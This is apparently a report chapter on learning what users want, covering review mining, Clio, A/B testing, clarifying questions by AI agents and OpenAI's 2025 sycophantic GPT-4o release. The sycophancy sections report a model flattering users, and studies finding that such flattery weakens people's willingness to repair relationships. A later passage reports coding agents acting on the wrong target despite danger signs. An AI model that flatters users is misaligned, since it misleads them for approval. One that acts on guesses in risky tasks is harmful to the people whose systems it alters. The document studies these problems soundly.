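Developers who mine feedback usually collect it, remove the noise, classify what remains as faults, requests or praise, group messages on the same topic, rank the groups, and check the most important ones with users. *AR-Miner* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2014) automated most of this for four Android apps. It splits each review into sentences and discards those that would not help a developer. The share of sentences worth keeping averaged 35.1% and ranged from 24.6% for the game Tap Fish to 55.4% for Facebook.

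The *precision* of such a filter is the share of the items it flags that are correct, and its *recall* is the share of the correct items that it flags. The *F1 score* combines them into one number between 0 and 1, which is high only if both are high. AR-Miner's filters had F1 scores between 0.761 and 0.877. These scores somewhat overstate how well the filters work, because the researchers trained each filter fifty times and kept the version that did best on the test sentences.

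For finding unplanned uses, the rules for what counts as noise matter more than the scores. AR-Miner discards questions and descriptions of what people do with an app. That makes sense for finding bugs, but those sentences are the most likely to reveal unplanned uses. A receptionist who writes "I fill all my gaps from the cancellations list" has neither complained nor asked for anything. A help desk can also miss an unplanned use if it answers a question such as "How do I delete a booking?" without asking why she wants to.

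Maalej and Nabil (2015) classified reviews as bug reports, feature requests, descriptions of user experience or plain ratings. Star ratings and other metadata alone did not classify reviews well. Adding the review text gave precision of 70% to 95% and recall of 80% to 90%. *Analysing app reviews for software engineering* (Dąbrowski, Letier and colleagues, 2022) surveys 182 papers from 2012 to 2020. For sorting reviews by type of request, it reports a median precision of 80% and a median recall of 82%, with precision ranging from 35% to 94%.

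A classifier that scores well in a test can still flag mostly irrelevant reviews if few of them contain a new requirement. Suppose the clinics' firm collects 10,000 reviews, of which 300 contain one. A classifier finds 80% of these, or 240, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,700, or 485. Only 240 of the 725 flagged reviews contain a new requirement, a precision of about 33%. If 2,000 of the reviews had contained one, the same classifier would have flagged 1,600 correctly and 400 wrongly, a precision of 80%. A published precision is therefore a poor guide unless new requirements were about as common in the test reviews as they are in the firm's own.

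A list that is one-third right may still be useful because it saves reading time. Chen and colleagues estimated that one person would need 7.4 hours to go through 2,000 sentences from Facebook reviews, compared with half an hour of labelling for AR-Miner. At the manual rate, reading 10,000 one-sentence reviews would take 37 hours, and reading only the 725 flagged ones would take less than three. The 60 requirements that the classifier missed are more worrying. It was trained on past requests, so it may well miss the most unusual ones.

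The researchers tested AR-Miner's grouping and ranking on reviews of SwiftKey, a keyboard app whose makers ran a forum where users voted on suggestions. Seven of the forum's ten most popular open suggestions matched topics in AR-Miner's top ten. The tool missed the other three, which were customisable smileys, automatic expansion of abbreviations, and support for Thai. But the ranking gave 85% of the weight to how much people had written about a topic, which is close to counting votes, so some agreement was to be expected.

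"More themes" came first on both lists, but last of 22 when the researchers ranked topics only by how low their star ratings were. Feature requests in Pagano and Maalej's sample averaged 3.89 stars, about two more than bug reports, so a developer who puts the angriest reviewers first will generally see faults before requests for new features. The receptionist who wants distances on her list is probably pleased with the program. Dąbrowski and colleagues point out that the number of requests isn't enough to set priorities either, because developers also have to consider cost and the needs of other people.

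The last step, checking with users, is hard with reviews. About 90% of the reviewers in Pagano and Maalej's collection wrote only once, and some used names such as "????". Developers can reply to a review, and some reviewers then update their reviews. Support messages are easier to follow up because they have a return address. A firm could therefore learn more from twenty support messages than from several hundred reviews.

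### Results with language models

Language models can do several of these steps without a specially trained classifier. *From Online User Feedback to Requirements* (Mallya, Ferrari and colleagues, 2025) tested five small open models that run on an ordinary workstation: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 Mini. The models sorted 512 app reviews into feature requests, bug reports and others, and 1,278 reviews by the quality they concerned, such as usability. F1 scores were about 0.47 to 0.68. Sorting by quality was difficult, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the average F1 score for that task only from 0.47 to 0.51.

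These scores look lower than the earlier medians, though the datasets differ and the models had no task-specific training. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. Better models could greatly improve the firm's list. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of the irrelevant reviews instead of 5%, the proportion of real requirements on the list would rise from 33% to 71%.

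The same models then wrote requirements documents from 90 reviews. One of the researchers scored the documents from 1 to 5 on qualities such as completeness, clarity and whether the model had made requirements up, and the average was about 3. Mallya and colleagues give the example of turning "add dark mode" into "The system shall provide a dark mode option". The new sentence is more formal but still doesn't explain why anybody wants dark mode. Someone who finds a bright screen painful at night might be just as happy with a dimmer one, and someone who wants the battery to last longer might be just as happy with a warning about which features use the most power.

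*Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026) adds a case study of two much larger models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which grew out of a collaboration with Huawei. The models had to link related items across a software project's records and explain the links. Across the old and new experiments, the researchers found that performance depended strongly on the task and that no model was consistently best. They did not give the larger models any reviews to classify, so the comparison that would matter most to the clinics' firm is missing. A firm could still use the linking task to trace a request to the code change that met it.

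### Learning from conversations nobody reads

A log of clicks shows which buttons people press, while a log of conversations with an AI assistant shows what they asked for in their own words. But they were addressing the assistant, not its designers, and these conversations are far more private than reviews.

Anthropic built Clio to study conversations with its assistant, Claude, without having analysts read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described the method in 2024:

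1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short note on what the person was trying to do, leaving out identifying details.
2. Another program converts each note into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the notes that are close together.
3. A language model names each group and arranges the groups under broader headings.
4. The system drops groups that involve too few people, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

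Analysts using Clio don't have to decide in advance what to look for. In a million conversations, it found a lot of programming, as expected, but also groups of conversations about interpreting dreams, solving crosswords and preparing for disasters. An analyst with a fixed list of business uses would have put all three under "other".

In OpenAI's study of its own users, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), software removed personal details from messages, and models then assigned the messages to categories the researchers had chosen. The researchers did not read the messages themselves. Fixed categories are less likely to reveal unforeseen uses, but they make change easier to measure. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. In about two-thirds of writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise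 change text they had supplied. A designer might reasonably guess from this that users need to see exactly which words have changed, but would have to ask them to find out.

Clio's privacy rules exclude small groups to protect people who might be recognisable, but this also hides needs that few people have. The receptionist with poor eyesight and her accidental way of enlarging the screen would never appear in such a report.

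### People and reasons missing from the data

Reviewers are not a random sample of users, because most people write nothing and a small group writes repeatedly. Pagano and Maalej also chose the most downloaded apps in each category, which helps to explain the average rating of 4.13 stars. Developers of less successful apps may have more to learn from reviews but receive fewer of them.

People who have given up on a system are even harder to hear from. A clinic that has gone back to its paper diary stops sending support messages, and its usage log is empty. The firm would probably learn more by telephoning that clinic than by analysing another thousand reviews from satisfied clinics. User feedback also leaves out people who depend on the system without using it themselves, such as the clinic's patients in the outlying villages.

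Users tend to request a particular solution. One of AR-Miner's topics for SwiftKey was "swype feature", after a rival keyboard on which people typed by sliding a finger from letter to letter. The users who asked for it may have wanted to type faster, to type with one hand, or to stop missing small keys. Copying the rival would help all of them to some extent, but a developer who knew why they wanted the feature might find a better solution.

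Logs have the opposite problem, because they record what people do but not what they want. If receptionists open the auditors' list forty times a day, they may be filling gaps, or the main calendar may be so slow that the list is the quickest way to see who is coming. The firm should improve the list in the first case and fix the calendar in the second. A short phone call would settle which it is, and a morning at the reception desk might too.

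### Whether developers built what they found

Most of the evidence concerns how accurately tools sort feedback, not what happened to the product afterwards. In their 2022 survey, Dąbrowski and colleagues found only 23 papers that reported testing a tool with its intended users, with a median of nine participants. Some participants thought the tools would save them up to 75% of the time they spent on reviews. Saving time is a good reason to use such a tool, but these estimates don't show that anyone found better requirements.

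SwiftKey's developers had begun work on five of the seven popular suggestions that AR-Miner found in reviews. They already knew about these suggestions from their own forum, so the result shows that reviews contain requests worth building, but not that mining the reviews prompted the work. AR-Miner also found a request for third-party themes that, according to Chen and colleagues, was not on the forum. Chen and colleagues do not report whether SwiftKey acted on it.

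Researchers traced reviews of 100 Android apps to later changes in the code. Developers had addressed about half of the useful reviews on average, and those who did so received higher ratings. But a change that matches a review may have been planned before the review was written, and developers who attend to reviews probably look after their apps in other ways that could also raise ratings. To separate the effect of a requested feature from the rest of a release, a firm would have to give the feature to some randomly chosen users and not to others.

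## Finding out what users want with randomised experiments

A firm runs an *online controlled experiment*, or A/B test, when it gives a requested feature to some randomly chosen users and not to others. Version A is usually the current system, and version B has the change. According to *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022), the larger internet companies start testing more than 100 new versions every working day. An A/B test can include hundreds of thousands of users, whereas the student experiments on prototyping compared seven programs.

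Random assignment matters because people who use a feature differ from people who don't. Kohavi (2016), in slides for a talk at Yahoo, points out that users who see more error messages are less likely to leave a service. Heavy users see more errors and are also more likely to stay, so showing people extra errors would not keep them. Similarly, the clinics that open the cancellations list most often may fill the most gaps because they are the busiest. If the firm assigns clinics to the two versions by lot, it will spread busy and quiet clinics fairly evenly between them.

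### A test of one button

Suppose the firm also runs a web page where patients book appointments. Of the patients who visit it, 5% press a button to hear about earlier appointments, and a designer thinks a clearer label would attract more of them. An experiment would go like this:

1. The designer states a hypothesis, that the new label will make more patients press the button.
2. The firm chooses its overall measure of success before seeing any results. Here it is the share of visitors who press the button.
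3. Somebody calculates how many patients the experiment needs.
4. The program randomly assigns each patient to one label and shows that patient the same label on every visit.
5. Once enough patients have visited, an analyst compares the two shares and works out how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if the labels worked equally well.
6. The firm adopts the new label, keeps the old one or tries something else.

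Large companies usually start an experiment with a small group of users, in case the new version is broken. Microsoft described on the blog of its search engine, Bing (2013), how it ran a small experiment first and then extended the new version to about 10% of users.

For the third step, firms conventionally accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. They also want an 80% chance, called the experiment's *power*, of detecting the difference they care about if it exists. The first convention means that the measured gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors (a standard error is the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one). To pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in all. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer derive a rule of thumb from this:

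n = 16σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of users in each version, σ² is the variance of the measure and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a yes-or-no outcome with a current share of p, the variance is p(1−p). To detect a rise from 5% to 5.25%, the firm therefore needs

n = 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0025² = 121,600

or about 122,000 patients for each label. Detecting half that rise would take four times as many. A clinic with 1,000 new visitors a month would need twenty years to test the label, but 300 such clinics together could do it in less than a month.

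Experiments on receptionists are much harder. If the 300 clinics have two receptionists each, the firm can give each version to 300 receptionists, which is only enough to detect a rise from 5% to about 10% or more. Receptionists at the same desk also copy each other, so the firm would have to assign whole clinics to one version or the other, which makes small effects even harder to detect.

Small experiments can show large improvements that are unreliable. In 2021 the website GuessTheTest published an experiment in which a new page appeared to raise a site's success rate by 337%. Only 3 of the 82 visitors to the old page had taken the intended action, compared with 12 of the 75 visitors to the new one. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that detecting a 10% improvement would have taken 41,642 visitors per version. They had been involved in tens of thousands of experiments and had never seen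 an improvement close to 337%. After they and others complained, GuessTheTest added a note saying that the experiment was too small and suggesting that it be repeated.

### How often a promising idea works

Most ideas that reach an experiment fail. The 2022 paper and an earlier one by Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, collect these figures:

| Organisation or author | Date of source | What counted as success | Share |
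|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2009 | The idea improved the measure it was designed to improve | 33% |
| Avinash Kaushik, writer on web analytics | 2006 | Being right about what a customer wants | 20% |
| Bing | 2014 | The company believed its overall measure had truly improved | 15% |
| Google (about 12,000 experiments in 2009) | 2012 | The experiment led to a business change | 10% |
| Netflix | 2007 | The company did not consider the attempt wrong | 10% |
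| Booking.com | 2020 | The company believed its overall measure had truly improved | 10% |
| Airbnb search | 2022 | The company believed its overall measure had truly improved | 8% |

The definitions differ too much for anyone to rank the companies. Kohavi and Chen add that people often confuse ideas with experiments. If a team tests five versions of one idea and only the fifth works, its success rate is 20% counted by experiment but 100% counted by idea. Improvements may also become harder to find once a company has made the obvious ones.

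Even so, professionals had thought these ideas worth building, and they were usually wrong about the result. Professionals also overlook good ideas. In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested changing how Bing displayed ad headlines. According to Harvard Business Review, the change would have taken an engineer a few days, but managers gave it low priority and more than six months passed before an engineer tried it. It raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on online experiments.

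Experts may know something about what users want despite these success rates. Changes chosen at random might succeed far less than 10% of the time, and some of the failures were probably real improvements too small to detect. To measure expertise directly, a company would have to record experts' predictions before each experiment. Regis Hadiaris of Quicken Loans reported that after five years of running tests he could guess the outcome correctly about 33% of the time, which is no better than random guessing if he was choosing between better, worse and no difference.

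These figures are also weak evidence for Humphrey's principle. They show that designers predict users' behaviour badly, but users might have predicted their own behaviour correctly if asked.

### Apparent wins that are false

When few ideas work, many apparent successes are accidents. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 truly help. With 80% power, its experiments detect 80 of these. The other 900 do nothing, but 2.5% of them, or about 22, look like gains by chance. (The 5% risk is split equally between false gains and false losses.) The share of apparent wins that are false is

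0.025 × 0.9 / (0.025 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.22

or 22%. The company counts about 102 wins, almost exactly the number of good ideas it started with, but it has missed 20 good ideas and adopted about 22 useless ones. At Microsoft's success rate of 33%, only 5.9% of the wins would be false. If only 10% of ideas help and the experiments are so small that their power is 20%, more than half would be. Kohavi and colleagues found that even companies selling A/B testing software wrongly explain a 5% threshold as a 5% chance that a win is false.

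The calculation assumes that ideas which don't help have no effect. Harmful ideas produce fewer false gains, so the true share may be lower. But analysts often check the results every day and stop when they like what they see, which produces more false gains. *Bayesian Predictive Probabilities for Online Experimentation* (2025) tried several stopping rules on 345 experiments from a single month. A simple rule of this kind would have led to 78 early launches, 50 of them for versions that showed no clear effect when the experiments ran to the end. A rule based on the estimated chance of eventual success would have led to 26, of which 8 were for versions that showed no clear effect. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) cites an estimate by Berman and Van den Bulte (2022) that up to 25% of significant results, counting both gains and losses, were false when firms did not correct for running many tests.

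Repeating a surprising experiment is a good defence against all of this. It does not help if the company is measuring the wrong thing.

### The fault that made Bing look better

A programming fault in one of Bing's experiments gave some users very poor search results. Kohavi and colleagues report in their 2012 paper that the number of different queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives judged the search engine partly by its share of all queries and by its revenue, so the fault counted as a large improvement by those measures.

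The explanation is simple. People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and the advertisements looked more useful beside bad results. Kohavi and colleagues break the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The total number of queries in a search engine experiment is the number of users multiplied by sessions per user and queries per session. A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The experiment's design fixes the number of users in each version, so that number can't show which version is better. Queries per session should generally fall if people find answers faster, but they also fall if people give up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend sessions per user as the main measure, because satisfied people come back more often.

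Suppose someone uses Bing for ten sessions a month and makes two queries in each, or 20 in all. The fault raises her queries per session to 2.2 and her monthly total to 22. If she gradually becomes annoyed and uses Bing for only eight sessions a month, her total falls to 17.6, but a short experiment would end before that happened.

A measure of success is a specification, since it defines what the company wants from a new version in a form that can be checked. Like the clinic's rule of one patient per slot, Bing's measure depended on an assumption about people, that they search more when they are getting more out of searching. Anyone at Bing could have explained why that was false, so the requirement for a better measure was unrecognised rather than created by use. But Bing saw how badly the old measure could mislead only after a broken version.

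### The flattering version of ChatGPT

Data on returning users can mislead a company too. *Sycophancy* in an AI model is a tendency to flatter users and agree with them whether or not they are right. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that turned out to be much more sycophantic than the version it replaced.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before releasing the update. Its automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. It had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy.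 OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

The company completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. It thought the changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. An experiment that relied partly on the same kind of rating was unlikely to expose the fault. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

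*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less flattering account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *The New York Times*. OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The reporters heard that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to the chatbot's over-the-top praise and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody turned the discussion into a formal objection.

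Four employees also said that users who tried the new version were more likely to come back to it each day. If so, the faulty version did better on a measure much like the one Kohavi and colleagues recommended for Bing. People can switch search engines if the results are bad, but they may come back to a chatbot because it flatters them.

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so the update violated an existing requirement rather than revealing a new one. The release exposed a measure of success that did not reflect those guidelines. But the requirement had become more important as people used ChatGPT differently. OpenAI said that people had begun asking it for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier, and flattery does more harm to someone deciding whether to leave her husband than to someone formatting a table.

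The company promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the experiments looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, pay more attention to hands-on testers, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the restored version, among others, too sycophantic. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, but some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

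### Liking an answer and benefiting from it

Later experiments support the view that people may prefer answers that do them little good. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated its answers 9% higher for quality and trusted it more. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Some of them may have been right, and for them these changes would be no loss. But willingness to repair the relationship also fell, by 28%, in a companion study that used written scenarios where other people had already judged the main character to be at fault.

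In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. People assigned to a sycophantic model felt more understood and found the conversations more helpful than those assigned to a neutral one. But they rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory, and they detected no change in how much time people spent with others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging model without being told which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that relied on this preference would release the kind of model whose users reported slightly less satisfaction with their social lives.

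Evidence from ordinary use supports the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for conversations with Claude that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions at odds with their own values. Severe cases of each kind made up fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm. Ratings were well below average when people seemed to have acted against their values, often with regret, but still above average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings can therefore reflect harm that people notice, but may miss harm they don't. The study is observational, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

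Whether people who choose flattery really want it is a separate dispute, but a company can at least measure later results as well as immediate approval. For example, the clinics' firm could count how many patients were seen sooner instead of how many pressed the button.

### What a two-week average can miss

An experiment compares only versions that somebody has thought of and built. Microsoft tested six designs for a "Find a home" box on its property website, and the best raised revenue by almost 10%. The test couldn't show whether a seventh design would have done better. The clinics' firm could test labels for years without learning that receptionists want to see which patients live nearby. It still needs reviews, support messages and mornings at the reception desk to get ideas for what to test.

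Averages can also hide harm to some users. If a new screen saves 95% of receptionists one minute a day but slows the other 5% by ten minutes, the average saving is 27 seconds, so the new screen looks better. The receptionist with poor eyesight may be among the 5%. The firm can analyse such groups separately if it knows who belongs to them, but effects are harder to detect in small groups, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false result.

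Rare harms are even harder to detect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI estimated, after releasing GPT-5, that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By the formula for sample size, an experiment would need about 2.3 million users per version to detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.077%. A small trial could not have detected that rise, even if OpenAI had been looking for it.

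The effect of a change can also vary over time. People may click on a new button because it is new, and the effect fades once they are used to it. Or they may be slow with a new screen at first because they are used to the old one. Kohavi and colleagues warn in the 2012 paper against reading much into early trends in the daily results, which can look like these effects. In one experiment, the running average began well below zero and climbed for four days, as if users were growing to like the feature. But a running average that starts with an unlucky day will usually climb as more data arrive, even if nobody's behaviour changes.

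A longer experiment gives users time to get past the novelty of a change, but the firm has to know how long to wait. The receptionists did not start filling gaps from the cancellations list until some weeks after installation. A two-week experiment with the list switched on in half the clinics would probably have shown no effect.

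## AI agents that ask questions or show a preview before acting

An AI agent usually works for one person, so it can ask her what she wants or show her what it is about to do. A firm testing two versions of a screen, by contrast, needs thousands of users to learn which one works better. Questions and previews both take up some of the user's time, and neither helps much if she doesn't yet know what she wants.

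### What a request leaves out

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a user, played by a language model, who asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. The assistant model writes one that also converts the text to lower case, removes punctuation and drops common words such as "the". The result fits the request, but the user wanted to keep the common words. A request is *underspecified* when, as here, several results would satisfy it but the person wants only some of them.

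Whether a request is underspecified depends on what else the agent can see. If the project already contained ten similar functions that kept every word, the agent could have followed their example. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that the same words can be enough in one context and not in another.

An ambiguous instruction differs from an incomplete one. "Email the patients with the new form" could mean attaching the form to a message, or writing only to patients who have already filled it in. If the clinic hasn't sent the form to anyone yet, only the first meaning makes sense and the agent doesn't need to ask. "Email the new form to every patient" has just one meaning, but it leaves unclear whether people who left the clinic last year count as patients.

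An agent may also fail because it lacks the skill. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counts a programming task as underspecified only if the missing information would stop an expert from solving it. If an expert could solve the task with the same information, the agent needs to be better at programming, and more answers from the user won't help it much.

### When a question is worth asking

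An agent should ask a question when it expects the answer to save more time than the question takes. Suppose a clinic's practice manager asks for a report on missed appointments, and there is a 60% chance that she wants it arranged by doctor. If a wrong guess wastes 40 minutes and a question takes 2, the agent should ask, because arranging the report by doctor without asking would waste 16 minutes on average.

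| What the agent does | Calculation | Average cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on the likeliest reading | 0.4 × 40 | 16 |
| Asks, and the answer is always right | 2 | 2 |
| Asks, and the answer is right 65% of the time | 2 + 0.35 × 40 | 16 |
| Shows a 6-minute preview, which she judges correctly 95% of the time | 6 + 0.05 × 40 | 8 |

A question saves 14 minutes on average if the manager's answer is reliable, and nothing if it is right only 65% of the time. Her answer could be wrong because she misunderstood the question or because she wrongly predicted what she would want, as the users who asked TRW for a one-second response time may have done. The preview is better than the question if her answers would be right less than 85% of the time.

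The figure for the preview assumes that every misjudgement adds 40 minutes and that the agent can tell from a rejected preview what she wants instead. If the agent had to prepare a second preview after each rejection, the average would rise to about 10 minutes, which is still less than 16.

Whether asking is worthwhile also depends on the other numbers. If the agent were 95% sure, or if a wrong guess wasted only 5 minutes, acting would waste 2 minutes on average and asking would save no time. If the manager had asked it to delete duplicate patient records, and a mistake would take 40 hours to repair, a reliable answer would be worth having even if the agent were 99% sure.

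Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a rule of this kind on the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The rule did at least as well as the best confidence thresholds tuned by hand for each task. Under such a rule, a question has no value as information if its answer wouldn't change what the agent does, as *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows formally. Acting can also be a way of asking, because the user may correct the result. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares the value of a question with the value of acting, being corrected and acting again. If the agent can redo the report in ten seconds, it may as well produce one and let the manager correct it.

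The calculation works only if the agent accurately estimates its chance of being wrong. A model that assigns 97% probability to an interpretation that is right 60% of the time will calculate an expected loss of 1.2 minutes and act without asking, although the actual expected loss is 16 minutes.

### Whether models notice that something is missing

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) proposed that a language model should interview people about their preferences with open-ended questions before making decisions for them, instead of having them write a full prompt or label examples. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) applied clarifying questions to programming. According to *Curiosity by Design* (2025), ClarifyGPT found that prompting a model to ask when it was uncertain could improve its code without retraining. Much of the work before Ambig-SWE left out only one detail at a time, but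 a real programming job can have several connected gaps.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues started with 500 real problem reports from SWE-bench Verified, whose human checkers had judged the reports complete enough to work from. GPT-4o shortened each report, mostly by removing code samples and error messages. Agents then worked from the full report, the short one, or the short one plus a simulated user they could question. GPT-4o also played the user, answering only from the full report and otherwise replying that it didn't have the information.

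The six models almost never asked questions unless they were required to. When they were, all six solved significantly more problems than they had from the short reports alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the performance it had with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

In a second experiment, each agent received either the full or the short report without being told which. Some instructions merely allowed questions if anything was unclear, and others called them critical to success. The table gives the share of short reports on which the agent failed to ask ("missed") and the share of full reports on which it asked anyway ("needless").

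| Model | Questions allowed: missed | Questions allowed: needless | Questions urged: missed | Questions urged: needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Encouraging the models to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything and made DeepSeek ask less. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds. GPT-4o had cut more technical detail from the short reports than people typically leave out, which made them unusually easy to recognise, so the models might do worse on ordinary vague requests.

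The models also differed in what they asked. In the experiment with compulsory questions, Qwen 3 Coder asked an average of six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 asked four. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about what they could not find there. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which used 700 underspecified software tasks and a simulated user, found that answerable questions tend to concern behaviour the user can observe rather than the program's internal state. A receptionist can say what happens when she books a twin, but she may guess if an agent asks her which database field identifies a patient. That question may then be no more useful than the one with the 65% answer.

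These models are now old, but *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested newer ones with various kinds of simulated users. On information-finding tasks, where the simulated users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions that all the models asked, 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, 53% concerned one the user had already stated, and the rest concerned no requirement. Of the simulated users' answers, 9% contradicted the task.

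Models don't need to ask about everything, because they often guess correctly. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for giving travel advice, describing products and explaining code. They left different requirements out of the prompts and checked whether the outputs met them anyway. The study had no real or simulated users, although three people helped choose the requirements. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. It did so for 70.7% of requirements about format but only 22.9% of those that apply under certain conditions, such as a warning about bad weather.

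Correct guesses could be lost when a developer switched to a different version of a model, and unstated requirements were almost twice as likely as stated ones to suffer a drop of more than 20%. But stating every requirement also caused problems. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, the two models in this part of the study, followed an average of 98.7% of requirements given one at a time. When a prompt contained 19 requirements, GPT-4o followed 85.0% of them and Llama 79.7%. An agent that adds every answer to its standing instructions may therefore stop following some of those instructions.

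An agent should at least ask more often when a mistake would do more harm. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested whether agents do this, using 69 kinds of system administration task based on real incidents. It varied how clearly an instruction identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. Agents including Claude Code and Codex acted on the wrong thing mostly when the target was unclear, and signs of serious danger had only a weak effect on what they did.

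One way to detect a gap in a request is to have the model write several programs for it and run them on the same input. If one program keeps the word "the" and another drops it, the request didn't specify which to do. This method fails when every program makes the same wrong assumption, because the outputs match and the agent treats the assumption as correct.

### Training a model to ask

Ordinary training rewards each reply by itself, so a complete-looking answer tends to score better than a question. Wu and colleagues instead had a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply, then scored the whole conversation on the quality of the result, how much the user had to read and write, and how engaging another model judged it to be. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to prefer replies that led to high scores. With this scoring, asking which words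 to keep scores well because it leads to a correct program.

In a test, 201 people each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the trained model, the original model, or the original model with a prompt telling it to ask questions. People using the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than people using the original and took 10.4% less time. They also took 15.6% less time than people using the prompted model, so adding the prompt must have made the work about 6% slower than with the original model alone. One participant complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over".

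The trained model also asked more needless questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 53% of the unclear ones, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If a needless question takes 2 minutes and a useful one saves 14, as in this report's example, the training saves time overall when more than about 7% of requests are unclear.

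Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also found prompting insufficient, because models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their training treats when to ask and what to ask as separate skills. It rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and adds a second reward or penalty depending on whether the request was unclear. To calculate these rewards, someone must know the correct answer and label the unclear requests beforehand. That is possible for a factual query, but not when a receptionist doesn't yet know what she wants.

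### Plans, drafts and trial runs

Instead of asking, an agent can show the user its plan. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a Microsoft research system that browses the web, writes code and handles files. It works with the user as follows:

1. If the request seems unclear, the system asks a question.
2. It lists the steps it intends to take in plain language. The user can edit the list or ask for changes, and nothing happens until she accepts it.
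3. While it works, she can interrupt and take over the browser. It asks her for help only after its own attempts have failed.
4. At the end she can look through what it did and ask about the result.

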